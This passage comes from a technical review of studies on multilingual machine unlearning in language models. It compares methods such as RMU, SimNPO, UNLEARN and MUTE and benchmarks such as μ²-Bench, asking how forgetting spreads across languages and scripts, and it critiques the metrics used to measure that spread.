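Changing only the language of the question brought back little, and every method still removed more than 90%. Changing both languages brought back much more with RMU and SimNPO. SimNPO removed 82% on average, but it reached 90% in only 30% of the other languages. Skow and colleagues write that fewer than a fifth of the alternative routes closed as fully as the trained one, but this is true only of RMU.

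Gradient difference seems to be the best of the three, but its effect was uneven across languages. On average it overshot the retain-only reference model, yet 29% of the other languages did not reach 90% removal.

One possible cause of the overshoot is that the model learns to answer everything in the pivot language, since the retain examples are all in that language and gradient difference weights them five times as heavily as the forget examples. This would lower the likelihood of any answer in another language, right or wrong. Measuring the likelihood of retained facts in those other languages would test this explanation.

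### The languages that kept the most

For each unlearned model, Skow and colleagues identified the language that kept the largest share of its access. With RMU, this was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in 10. No language dominated with the other methods. With SimNPO, Kannada came first in 5 models, all of them Llama, and Russian and Simplified Chinese in 3 each. With gradient difference, the top languages were Russian, Simplified Chinese and North Levantine Arabic, with 4 models each, and in 12 models no language stayed above the reference.

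Most of the languages on these lists are low-resource, but Russian and Chinese appear for every method. In the five-language study, unlearning in English also affected these two languages least.

This ranking includes only languages in which training gave the model enough access to the facts. A language the model handles badly therefore can't come last, however little forgetting spreads to it. That probably gives languages such as Russian and Chinese more chances to appear.

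### Does forgetting follow the same paths as learning?

A developer could predict where forgetting will spread if the languages that gain most from training also lose most from unlearning. Skow and colleagues ranked languages by gain and by loss and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 when only the question changed language. When both question and answer changed, it ranged from 0.35 for RMU on Llama to 0.90 for gradient difference on Tiny Aya.

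These high correlations are partly built into the calculation. Let $p_B$ be the likelihood of the right answer before training on the facts. With $p_{FT}$ (after training) and $p_U$ (after unlearning) as in the formula for residual access, the comparison is between

$$p_{FT}-p_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_{FT}-p_U.$$

Both differences contain $p_{FT}$, so a language with a high score after training tends to rank high in both. Suppose training raises two languages from 0.10 to 0.80 and 0.40, and unlearning lowers them to 0.40 and 0.10. The first gains more and loses more, but it also keeps more of the fact. The correlation is therefore of little use for predicting which languages will be safe. Skow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

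Their other results suggest that the best language for learning facts differs from the best pivot for unlearning them. Facts learned in Spanish spread furthest in all three model families, while English ranked between sixth and tenth. But when models had learned the facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, unlearning in English with SimNPO in all three families left them least accessible in the other five languages.

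They repeated this test with a set of six Latin-script languages and a set that included Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. English was the best single pivot in eight of the nine combinations of model and language set, and Indonesian was the best for Tiny Aya with the Latin-script set. Even the best pivot left 44% to 77% of the access in the other five languages, and the worst left 87% to 94%. Japanese and Turkish were each the worst pivot in its set for all three models.

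After unlearning in English alone, 55% of the models' free-form answers still contained the whole fact, averaged over the nine combinations. Only 3% of the answers were gibberish.

Unlearning in a pivot language may not remove every fact even in that language. After a model had unlearned an author born in Baku, Skow and colleagues asked in English for the author's full name in two ways. The right answer had a likelihood of 0.83 when the prompt began "Tell me" and 0.62 when it was an ordinary question with a different word order. The stopping rule averages over 100 facts, so unlearning can stop while individual facts remain.

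### Why the three studies disagree

| | Xiang and colleagues | Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues | Skow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition languages | One in the main grid, several in other runs | All ten | One in the main test, six in other runs |
| Loss | Mainly DPO with refusals | Gradient difference, with or without a penalty, and NPO | SimNPO, RMU and gradient difference |
| Stopping point | Five passes | Five passes | At least 95% removed in the pivot |
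| Measure | Meaning of the written answer | Likelihood of the correct answer | Likelihood compared with the retain-only reference model |

The languages in which the model learned the facts probably make the biggest difference. With SimNPO, Skow and colleagues found that the model kept several times as much access to the facts in held-out languages where it had learned them as in those where it had not. The ten-language study tested only the first, harder case. The main grid of the five-language study mostly tested pivot languages in which the model had not learned the facts, so its result for Turkish doesn't predict what happens to facts that a model learned only in English.

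The choice of loss matters even when forgetting in the pivot language is equal, as the gap between RMU and gradient difference shows, and it matters more when the number of passes is fixed. Xiang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with other losses, on models whose starting scores match Gemma's. Unlearning in English removed 42 of the Chinese-trained model's 91 points with DPO, 54 with NPO and 79 with gradient ascent.

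Unlearning in Chinese with the same gradient-ascent loss removed only 40 points, which makes the English result less impressive. It would be strange if English were twice as good as Chinese at removing facts the model learned in Chinese. More likely, the English run damaged the model more broadly or had gone further by the time it stopped. A stopping rule like that of Skow and colleagues would have ended each run at a similar degree of forgetting in its own pivot language.

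The measures also treat refusals and changes of language differently. A model that refuses to answer scores close to zero in the five-language study, even if it retains the fact. The likelihood of the expected sentence can reveal that the fact remains, but it can also fall because the model has become more likely to answer in another language, whether or not it has lost the fact. A judge that compares meaning across languages could still recognize a correct answer in the other language. Hwang and colleagues found such language confusion to be widespread in multilingual models, and Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that a model that had unlearned in Indonesian with gradient difference tended to answer Indonesian questions in English.

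## Making one-language unlearning reach further through subspaces and layers

After unlearning in one language, a model often keeps the same facts in others. Two methods are meant to target what the languages share. UNLEARN, by Tyler Lizzo and Larry Heck, looks for the directions in the weights that belong to the forget set and subtracts them. MUTE, by Taoran Li, Varun Chandrasekaran and Zhiyuan Yu, updates a single middle layer. Both caused forgetting in languages with no forgetting examples. But UNLEARN often failed when the other language used a different script, and MUTE pushed the right answers far below their level before the model trained on them.

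### Finding, separating and subtracting a subspace

*UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) presents a method for removing a whole task, such as solving maths word problems, without a forget loss.

To find the subspace tied to the task, they replace the model's weights with random ones and train on the task one layer at a time, from first to last, keeping the other layers frozen. They stop training each layer when the validation error stops falling. They train only the attention matrices. In each layer, they force the trained matrix $T$ to be a product $FG$ of two narrow matrices with inner dimension 16, so $T$ can use at most 16 independent directions.

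Next they separate this subspace from what the model should keep. They train a matrix for a related task in the same way and break both matrices down into singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix acts. From each singular vector $v_k$ of the forget task, they subtract the part that lies along the vectors $u_j$ of the retained task:

$$v_k'=v_k-\sum_j\frac{v_k\cdot u_j}{u_j\cdot u_j}\,u_j.$$

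If $v=(3,4)$ and the retained task has the single direction $u=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$, which has no component along $u$. Finally, the method rebuilds a matrix $T'$ from the new vectors and subtracts it from the pretrained weights $W$. A later version subtracts the mixture $\alpha T'+(1-\alpha)T$, so lowering $\alpha$ below 1 also removes some of what the two tasks share.

Subtracting the subspace for word problems without the separating step lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy on word problems from 0.483 to 0.017, but it also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic from 0.991 to 0.633. With the separating step, accuracy was 0.087 on word problems and 0.956 on arithmetic. Lizzo and Heck failed to do the reverse, removing arithmetic while protecting word problems, as accuracy on arithmetic fell only to 0.825. They suggest that the arithmetic subspace lies inside the one for word problems, which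 would leave little to subtract. A forget set about some invented authors and a retain set about others could overlap in the same way.

The evidence for UNLEARN is its results, and it isn't obvious why its first step works. Two networks that start from different random weights usually represent the same thing in different coordinates, so a matrix trained in a random network has no clear reason to line up with the pretrained weights.

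### Seven versions of TOFU

In January 2026, the same researchers tested UNLEARN across languages in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. They translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added Romanized Hindi and pinyin versions. Fluent bilingual reviewers read 400 examples per version and found that between 93.25% (pinyin) and 99.25% (Italian) kept the facts and the author's identity intact.

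The experiments use the 10% split, which has 400 forget questions. They count forgetting as successful when forget quality exceeds 0.1, a stricter threshold than the 0.05 used by Maini and colleagues. The paper describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model, but that can't be right, because the model scores close to zero before unlearning. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, which uses the same data, defines it in the usual way, as a comparison with a reference model trained only on the retain set. Scores before unlearning were close to zero in every version of the dataset, so the models had most likely learned about the dataset's authors in all of them. The held-out languages in this study would then be acquisition languages.

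The next table shows results for Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model from Cohere, after unlearning in English. FLAT is a loss that needs only examples of what to forget.

| Method | Forget quality, English | Utility, English | Forget quality, Spanish | Utility, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.550 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.519 |
| Gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.000 | 7 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.000 |
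| Gradient difference | 6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.498 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.059 |
| NPO | 0.047 | 0.121 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.049 |
| FLAT | 0.077 | 0.526 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.234 |
| UNLEARN | 0.315 | 0.505 | 0.248 | 0.421 |

UNLEARN is the only method that passes in Spanish, and the same is true for Llama 3 and Mixtral. In English, its lead depends on the threshold, because at 0.05 FLAT would also pass in all three models, with slightly higher utility than UNLEARN.

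The scores don't quite support Lizzo and Heck's conclusion that most methods fail to remove facts outside the unlearning language. A low forget quality means only that the model differs from the reference, in either direction. A model with zero utility fails because it is broken, and it probably can't provide much information about Carmen Montenegro in any language. The table does show that the loss-based methods damaged Spanish far more than UNLEARN did. Gradient difference left English almost unharmed and cut Spanish utility by nine tenths, though one very low score among the nine that make up utility could account for much of that drop.

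### Aya 23 tested in English

Lizzo and Heck applied UNLEARN in one language at a time and tested in all the others to see how far forgetting spreads. The table gives the results for Aya 23 on English questions. Its last column converts forget quality, which is a p-value, back into $D$, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of Truth Ratios. With 400 questions on each side, the p-value is roughly $2e^{-400D^2}$.

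| Unlearning language | Forget quality | Utility | Approximate gap $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.550 | 0.37 |
| English | 0.315 | 0.505 | 0.07 |
| Italian | 0.229 | 0.516 | 0.07 |
| Spanish | 0.192 | 0.407 | 0.08 |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.134 | 0.452 | 0.08 |
| Pinyin | 0.086 | 0.316 | 0.09 |
| Hindi | 0.008 | 0.381 | 0.12 |
| Chinese | 0.0005 | 0.312 | 0.14 |

Italian, Spanish and Romanized Hindi pass the 0.1 threshold, and the other three languages fail. The failures look smaller when measured by the gaps than by the p-values. Unlearning in Chinese missed the threshold by a factor of about 200 but closed roughly three fifths of the original gap. Some of that may be damage rather than forgetting, because English utility fell from 0.550 to 0.312. Chinese was the worst pivot for English on both forgetting and utility, while Italian did about as well as English itself.

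Forgetting also transferred poorly in the other direction, from English to Hindi and Chinese. Aya 23 scored 0.040 in Hindi and 0.046 in Chinese, but 0.149 in Romanized Hindi and 0.153 in pinyin.

### Unlearning in every language but one

Lizzo and Heck also unlearned jointly in all the languages except one and tested on the held-out language. When that language was English, Aya 23 reached a forget quality of 0.285 and a utility of 0.485. This forget quality is better than that from unlearning in any other single language, and the result is close to that of unlearning in English directly.

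| Model and held-out language | Best single other language | All others jointly | The language itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23, English | 0.229 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| Aya 23, Spanish | 0.248 | 0.165 | 0.272 |
| Aya 23, Hindi | 0.178 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Aya 23, Chinese | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Llama 4, English | 0.254 | 0.310 | 0.369 |
| Llama 4, Spanish | 0.218 | 0.423 | 0.493 |
| Magistral, Chinese | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.181 |

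The paper reports an improvement for every held-out language, but Spanish in Aya 23 is an exception. Unlearning in English alone gave a score of 0.248, and adding five more versions lowered it to 0.165. But the difference is small, since $D$ rises only from about 0.07 to 0.08.

The results for Hindi and Chinese are harder to interpret as tests of an unseen language because the study treats the two scripts of a language as separate languages. The joint run for Hindi therefore apparently included Romanized Hindi, which had already reached 0.178 on its own. A cleaner test would leave out both scripts.

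Even so, adding languages mostly helped here, unlike in Lu and Koehn's twenty-language run. The models in that run had not learned the falsehoods in any of the added languages, while the models here had most likely learned about the authors in all of them. The two experiments also used different methods.

### The same words in another script

Romanized Hindi has the same words and grammar as Hindi in Devanagari, so comparing the two isolates the effect of script better than comparing two languages does. With Aya 23, switching the unlearning data from Devanagari to Latin letters raised forget quality in English from 0.008 to 0.134. Translation errors can't explain this, since the reviewers found slightly more of them in the Romanized version.

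Within Hindi, forgetting in Aya 23 transferred both from Devanagari to Latin letters (0.156) and from Latin letters to Devanagari (0.178). In Llama 3, it transferred only from Latin letters to Devanagari (0.153) and narrowly missed the threshold in the other direction (0.090). For Llama 4, the paper reports transfer from Latin letters to Devanagari as 0.285 in one table and 0.085 in two others, so it is unclear whether that model met the threshold.

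Skow and colleagues found that unlearning transferred much less in their Hindi experiment. Unlearning with questions in one script had little effect on questions in the other, even though their setup was in one way easier because only the question changed script. They infer that the methods they tested block particular forms of a question and leave the meaning behind it accessible.

UNLEARN may be better at crossing scripts than SimNPO and RMU, the methods in that experiment. Aya 23 resembled a model never trained on the authors, which could hardly have happened if the right answers had stayed almost as likely as before. But the two studies also used different models and measures, and Skow and colleagues stopped every run after 100 updates. Running UNLEARN on their Hindi questions would settle the question.

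Better multilingual models reduced some of the failures. After unlearning in English, forget quality in Hindi rose from 0.040 in Llama 3 to 0.085 in Llama 4, still short of the threshold. After unlearning in Chinese, forget quality in English rose from 5 × 10⁻⁹ in Mixtral to 0.0017 in Magistral, a newer model from the same company. English utility was about 2% of its original value in Mixtral and 61% in Magistral. After unlearning in Hindi, forget quality in English did not improve, at about 0.002 in Llama 3 and 0.001 in Llama 4.

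### Is part of the knowledge independent of language?

Lizzo and Heck explain their results with a subspace that all the languages share, which they call an interlingua, plus a smaller remainder for each language. To test this, they subtracted only the overlap between all the languages' subspaces from the model. The model then passed the forgetting test in every language, and utility stayed high. When they subtracted one language's remainder instead, the model forgot only in that language, with a modest loss of utility.

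This is good evidence that the subspaces overlap and that the overlap affects the answers. It is weaker evidence that the overlap is independent of language, because a language-independent representation shouldn't depend on the script, and the failures across scripts suggest that this one does. If Hindi training revealed the same shared subspace as English training, subtracting the Hindi subspace should have removed the English answers, but it did so only partly.

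The remainders could explain why forgetting sometimes fails to spread between languages, since Lizzo and Heck tie them partly to script. But an explanation that credits every success to the shared part and every failure to the remainder is hard to refute. It would be more convincing if measuring the overlap between two languages beforehand predicted how well forgetting spread between them. The numbers would fit just as well if overlap varied by degree and was larger between languages that share letters and tokens.

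Finding the overlap requires the forget set in every language, so the intervention that worked in all of them doesn't help someone who has forgetting examples only in English.

### What passing in one language proves

In October 2026, Lizzo and Heck drew a more cautious conclusion from the same data. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* distinguishes "behavioral forgetting" (passing a fixed test) from "information inaccessibility" (nobody can recover the information using a specified range of methods). Their main example is Llama 3, which, after unlearning in English, passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Romanized Hindi but failed in Hindi with a value of 0.040. They argue that one such failure is enough to show that passing the English test does not guarantee privacy.

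They want future tests to begin with the original questions, continue with paraphrases, translations and other scripts, and end with deliberate attempts to extract the information or teach it back to the model. A model that passed all of these tests could still retain the information.

The argument against relying on one test is sound, and heeding it would have improved the January paper, which called the same method's cross-lingual forgetting reliable. But the October paper also treats the Hindi failure as a sign that the facts remain accessible, and forget quality alone can't establish that. Utility in Hindi fell from 0.410 to 0.284 in that run, so the model may differ from the reference partly because unlearning damaged its Hindi. Reading the model's answers to the Hindi questions would show whether it still names the right genre or birthplace.

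### Choosing one layer to update

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) start from Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues' finding that unlearning mostly stays within one language. They suspect this happens because all the layers are updated at once, and their method, MUTE, updates only one.

To choose the layer, they compute two quantities for each layer $l$. The alignment $A_l$ compares the same questions in two languages. It is high when questions that have similar activations in one language also have similar activations in the other, and they average it over all pairs of languages. The language specificity $S_l$ is the average similarity between different questions in the same language, minus the average similarity between different questions in different languages. Near zero, the layer doesn't group questions by language.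 The candidates are the layers with

$$A_l\ge\bar A\quad\text{and}\quad S_l\le\alpha\,\min_m S_m,$$

where $\bar A$ is the mean alignment over all layers. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each model after looking at the curves, at values from 1.5 to 4.4. This gave layers 8 to 23 in Llama 3.1 8B, 5 to 22 in BLOOM 7B and 19 to 24 in Qwen2.5 7B. For RMU and SimNPO, they then take the earliest candidate at which alignment is near its peak, which is layer 9 in Llama, 5 in BLOOM and 19 in Qwen.

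They measured both quantities on the same chemistry questions they used as the forget set. The main text says they averaged over all supported languages, but the appendix says they averaged over the languages used for unlearning. Only the appendix's version would spare a developer from translating the forget set into every language.

### Chemistry forgotten in seven languages

The forget set was 203 high-school chemistry questions per language, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the retain set was about 2,000 history and law questions. Both came from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, and its professional translations. The models first trained on all these questions in every tested language, including those later held out of unlearning. Unlearning then used forget and retain examples in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

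The table shows Llama 3.1 after RMU at different layers, with accuracy averaged over the four held-out languages (German, French, Hindi and Italian).

| Updated layer | Chemistry accuracy, held-out languages | History and law accuracy, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 31.8% |
| 9 (chosen) | 1.0% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 71.5% | 51.5% |

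Updating layer 9 erased chemistry knowledge in the held-out languages and lowered history and law scores by about five points. The results were nearly the same when the examples were in German, French and Italian instead. Updating layer 30 changed almost nothing, even in English, and updating layer 2 ruined the model's performance in the held-out languages.

Li and colleagues say that this removes the knowledge rather than suppressing it at the output. They decoded the activations at intermediate layers into answer probabilities. For German chemistry questions, the probability of the right answer was 21.6% before the model trained on the questions, 27.4% after that training, and 1.1% after unlearning. A model that had only lost what it learned from the training would return to about 21.6%, so 1.1% is an overshoot. RMU scrambles activations, and it may have taught the model to break down whenever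 a question looks like chemistry.

The evidence for choosing the layer by alignment is also weaker than it appears in the table. With SimNPO, updating layer 2 worked almost as well as updating layer 9. Across all seven languages, accuracy was 0.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in history and law with layer 2, compared with 0.0% and 58.6% with layer 9. In Qwen, updating the chosen layer, 19, reduced chemistry accuracy in the nine held-out languages from 41.2% to 14.8%. Updating layer 12, which is outside the candidate range, reduced it to 1.3%, and history and law accuracy was 8.2%, compared with 9.9% for layer 19.

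As a baseline, Li and colleagues ran gradient ascent on all layers with the same three languages. At a high learning rate, it removed as much chemistry knowledge as MUTE but left only 20% accuracy in history and law, compared with 55% for MUTE. But gradient ascent has no retain loss, while MUTE's version of RMU protects retained examples. Running RMU on all layers would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of layer.

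Script made little difference in these experiments. In Llama, chemistry accuracy in Hindi fell from 64% to zero. In Qwen, held-out languages kept 37% of their chemistry accuracy if they used other scripts and 35% if they used the Latin alphabet. A whole school subject may be easier to recognise across scripts than one author's biography, especially since chemical formulas look the same in Hindi and English but an author's name does not. Skow and colleagues also applied RMU to a single layer on TOFU, but they unlearned in only one language and did not choose the layer by alignment. Three quarters of the original access remained in the worst language.

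## Benchmarks with languages left out of training

In Li and colleagues' chemistry experiments, the model had learned the facts in the held-out languages. μ²-Bench, which Hwang and colleagues published in September 2026, covers the easier case, in which a model neither learns nor unlearns the facts in those languages. LingTea did better on this benchmark than three ordinary unlearning methods, especially in the held-out languages, but the model still kept much of what it was meant to forget. In one run, the share of right answers about the people to be forgotten fell only from 80% to 71% in those languages. Unlearning can also remove knowledge that the model should keep, and two other benchmarks cover requests to forget something in only one language, or to forget only some of the facts about a person.

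### Four languages for training, four for testing

Hwang and colleagues built two settings from their 12 languages:

| Setting | Languages for learning and unlearning | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | Spanish, Latvian, Chinese, Urdu |
| Non-Latin | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | English, Latvian, Korean, Urdu |

Each group of four has two high-resource and two low-resource languages. The models are Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They learn 20 facts about each of 200 invented people in the four training languages, then unlearn the facts about 2, 6 or 10 of them (1%, 3% or 5%) in the same four languages.

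Before unlearning, Gemma answered 77% to 80% of the forget questions correctly in the held-out languages. Qwen answered 41% to 43% correctly in the Latin setting and 24% to 27% in the non-Latin one.

To compare methods fairly, Hwang and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate to the same limit on damage, at which the model keeps 90% of its original probability for the right answers about retained people in the training languages. Skow and colleagues instead brought every method to the same degree of forgetting and let the damage differ.

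A limit on damage prevents a method from scoring well by ruining the model, but it disadvantages gradient ascent and NPO, which run without retain examples in this benchmark and reach the limit early. When there were ten people to forget, Gemma still answered at least 98% of the forget questions correctly in the training languages after NPO. The limit also doesn't cover retained facts in the held-out languages.

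### Scoring a fact across all its languages

Suppose a model should forget ten facts, and an evaluator asks about each of them in four languages. The model still answers two of the ten questions correctly in every language, so its accuracy is 20% in each language and on average. These scores are the same whether it remembers the same two facts in every language or a different two in each. In the first case the model has forgotten eight facts, but in the second, anyone who can translate a question can still retrieve eight of the ten.

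Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore treat a fact and all its translations as one unit. Each fact $i$ gets a forgetting score

$$S_i=1-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}s_{i,\ell},$$

where $L$ is the set of tested languages. The term $s_{i,\ell}$ is either the length-adjusted probability of the right answer in language $\ell$, or 1 if a judging model accepts the written answer and 0 if it doesn't.

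The Knowledge Separability Score measures how well the forgetting score $S_i$ separates the facts to be forgotten from the retained ones. Its main version is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen forget fact has a higher $S_i$ than a randomly chosen retained fact, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and a model that treats both groups alike would score 0.5.

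Another version uses the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows what share of the facts belong to the forget set as more facts are included, starting from the highest forgetting score. Chance level is the forget set's share of all facts, or 0.01 for a 1% split. This version penalizes damage to retained facts much more heavily. In the study's training languages, pruning (deleting parts of the network) and gradient difference both had an ROC score of 0.91 on the 1% split, but their precision-recall scores were 0.12 and 0.46. Pruning had also damaged some retained facts. That split has 3,762 retained facts and 38 to forget, so if even 5% of the retained facts look forgotten, they outnumber the facts in the forget set by about five to one.

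The separability score does not solve the problem in the example because $S_i$ is itself an average over languages. Suppose the model answers every retained question correctly. If the same two facts survive in all four languages, they tie with the retained facts, and the ROC score is 0.9. If a different two survive in each language, the model leaks eight facts instead of two, but its ROC score rises to a perfect 1 because every forget fact scores at least 0.75 and every retained fact scores 0.

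A companion measure, the Knowledge Persistence Score, does detect this. It is the share of facts the model no longer gives in one language but still gives in another, out of all those it no longer gives in the first, averaged over the other languages. In the example, the score is 0 when the same two facts survive in every language and 0.25 when the surviving facts differ. Even 0.25 seems low, given that six of the eight facts missing in any one language are available in at least one of the others. The simplest measure would be the share of facts the model still gives in at least one language, compared with the same share for a retain-only reference model to account for lucky guesses.

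Hwang and colleagues applied both scores to Llama 3.1 8B. The model learned and unlearned facts in eight languages, with Afrikaans and Spanish held out from both steps. When the model had to forget 1% of the people, the best ROC score was 0.99 in the training languages and 0.76 in the held-out ones. At 5%, the best scores were 0.82 and 0.63. Part of the gap is unrelated to unlearning, because a retained fact that the model could never express in Afrikaans looks the same as a forgotten one.

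The persistence scores reported for NPO suggest that English is the most informative language to test in. Of the facts the model no longer gave in English, it still gave at most 17% in the other training languages, on average. For facts it no longer gave in Hebrew, the figure reached 44%. Llama is probably best at English, so a fact it can't produce in English is less likely to appear in another language.

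μ²-Bench uses the separability score but not the persistence score. Hwang and colleagues express it there as a percentage difference from the retain-only reference model, so 0 is the goal, and about −50 on the ROC version means chance level if the reference separates the facts perfectly.

### How much LingTea left behind

LingTea ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons on the training languages and in 72 of 84 on the held-out languages. Each set of 84 covers 12 combinations of model, setting and forget-set size, with seven measures for each. Four of the seven measures are versions of the separability score, calculated from the same probabilities and judged answers as two of the others. A method that ranks first on one measure will therefore tend to rank first on several, so the evidence is closer to 12 comparisons than to 84.

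Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it. Their result is good evidence for LingTea but weak evidence for adapting to language, because there were almost no differences between languages for it to adapt to. LingTea's retain loss relies more on copying the original model when that model predicts the text better. These models had just learned their facts nearly perfectly, with average probabilities of at least 99.7% in the training languages. If the model at that point serves as the original, the retain loss is almost entirely copying in every language.

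μ²-Bench does not include the obvious baseline, gradient ascent with copying and a fixed weight. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, that combination had a higher ROC score than gradient difference in all six held-out comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.01. Copying alone may explain much of LingTea's lead.

The next table gives the percentage of forget questions that the models answered correctly before and after LingTea, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

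| Model and setting | People to forget | Training languages | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Latin | 3% | 100.0 → 92.1 | 80.0 → 71.0 |
| Gemma, non-Latin | 5% | 100.0 → 97.5 | 79.1 → 75.5 |
| Qwen, Latin | 3% | 100.0 → 35.0 | 41.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen, non-Latin | 1% | 99.4 → 14.4 | 26.9 → 3.8 |

In each row, the held-out languages lost roughly the same proportion of their right answers as the training languages. Gemma's main problem was therefore that, within the limit on damage, it hardly forgot in the languages it was trained to forget in, rather than that forgetting failed to spread. This fits Skow and colleagues' finding that once unlearning has worked in the language in which a model learned the facts, little access to them remains in languages in which it never learned them.

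Unlearning looks much more effective when measured by probabilities than by the model's answers. In the first row, the average probability of the right answer in the training languages fell from 100% to 50%, but the model still gave the right answer 92% of the time.

The last row has the opposite problem, because Qwen's 3.8% is lower than the roughly 10% it would get by guessing at random from μ²-Bench's fixed lists of traits, some as short as the four seasons. This suggests that unlearning disturbed its answers about these people beyond removing the facts. The forget set in that row also covers only two people, so 3.8% is 6 right answers out of 160.

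The separability scores for held-out languages are harder to interpret. In the first row, the judged ROC version went from 51% below the reference before unlearning to 45% below it afterwards, so the model still barely distinguished forgotten people from retained ones. But Hwang and colleagues trained the reference model, unlike the unlearned one, on the retained facts in the held-out languages as well. Even perfect unlearning could leave a model below this reference, because it would be less accurate on the retained facts in Spanish or Urdu.

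### No general effect of script or resources

Hwang and colleagues also compared held-out languages by script and by resource level and found no general trend, though some patterns hold for one model or one measure. In Qwen, the probability of the right answer fell by a larger proportion in the Latin-script held-out languages than in the others in all 24 combinations of method, setting and forget-set size. This happened in both the Latin and non-Latin settings, so a script shared with the training languages can't be the reason. In Gemma, the probability fell further in the Latin-script languages in 9 of 12 cases in the Latin setting and in 2 of 12 in the non-Latin setting, as would be expected if sharing a script mattered. The judged answers were not this consistent in either model.

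The design provides little evidence about the effect of shared scripts. In the non-Latin setting, no held-out language shares a script with a training language, because Korean and Urdu use different scripts from Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. Only the Latin setting tests whether a shared script matters, and it has two training languages and two held-out languages.

Some of the percentages are also based on very few answers. In the non-Latin setting with two people to forget, Qwen started with 7 right answers out of 80 in the low-resource held-out languages, so LingTea's 71% drop there is a loss of five right answers.

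### "Lobos" for "wolves"

After NPO, Gemma sometimes answered questions about Terrance Costa, one of the invented people in μ²-Bench, with words from a different language than the question. Asked in English about his biggest fear, which is wolves, it replied with an English sentence that ended in "lobos", the Spanish word for wolves. English is a held-out language only in the non-Latin setting, so this model had learned about him in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. The experiment did not use Spanish. In other answers, Gemma gave his favourite season as "la primavera" and answered a Latvian question about his childhood toy with the English word "Kites".

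*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for this kind of error, which can affect a whole answer, a line or a single word. Hwang and colleagues give examples of answers that mix languages but don't report how often they occur, and all the examples are about Costa.

A single foreign word can make a measure based on word overlap score an answer that reveals the fact below a wrong one. ROUGE-L, one of the most common of these measures, uses the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order. The reference here is "Terrance Costa's biggest fear is fear of wolves." The answer with "lobos", which also had an extra "the", scores about 0.82. A wrong answer that replaced "wolves" with "snakes" would score 0.88. Nearly all the shared words come from the name and the question, so the one word that states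 the fact has little effect on the score.

When the whole answer changes language, it no longer overlaps with the reference at all. In a 2025 experiment by Hwang and colleagues, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese after unlearning in English. Exact matching was as misleading for retained facts as for forgotten ones, because it made the model appear to have lost facts it had retained. Outside Chinese, at most 1% of Qwen2's answers about retained people matched the reference exactly, while ChatGPT judged 90% to 94% of the answers to be right.

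The language-switching score is the percentage of overlapping three- to six-word fragments in each answer that a language detector classifies as being in a different language from the question. For questions in English, German, Korean and Russian, Qwen2 scored between 96 and 100. Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English, scored below 1 on the same questions. Llama 3.1 switched to Spanish when asked in English, scoring 99, but scored only 9 on German questions and less than 1 on Spanish, Hindi and Thai ones.

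This score detects when an answer switches entirely to another language, but it misses a single foreign word such as "lobos". Only one fragment of each length contains the last word of a sentence, so the Costa answer could score at most 19, and a language detector would probably classify "Fear of lobos" as English anyway.

The researchers suspect that a model switches to the language it represents most like English. On an index of how similar the internal representations are, Chinese was closest to English in Qwen2 (0.90, against 0.87 for German), and Spanish was closest in Llama 3.1 (0.94, against 0.93 for German). The gap in Llama 3.1 is so small that the index gives little reason to expect a switch to Spanish rather than German.

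The judge in μ²-Bench avoids these errors because it is instructed to accept the right fact in any language. However, judges may be stricter in some languages than in others, so *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* leaves the judge out of its main comparison and uses exact matches, ROUGE-L and a similarity score. Answers in the wrong language can therefore distort its main results.

### When forgetting should stop at one language

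That benchmark, by Pengyang Shao and colleagues, separates two kinds of request. In a global request, the model should forget a fact in every language. In a language-bound request, it should forget the fact in one language and keep it in the other nine, for example because a legal or cultural concern applies to that language community.

Shao and colleagues pair every topic to be forgotten with a similar one that the model should keep. Hurricane Helene is paired with Hurricane Milton, and the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics with the closing ceremony. They also match individual facts, such as the two hurricanes' death tolls. They use 500 matched pairs of facts for global requests and 300 for language-bound ones. Llama 3.1 8B learned all of these facts in all ten languages, including any held out from unlearning.

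The table gives ROUGE-L scores for three of the six methods, averaged over runs with each language as the pivot.

| Model | Global: target in pivot | Global: target elsewhere | Global: neighbour elsewhere | Language-bound: target in pivot | Language-bound: target elsewhere | Language-bound: neighbour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
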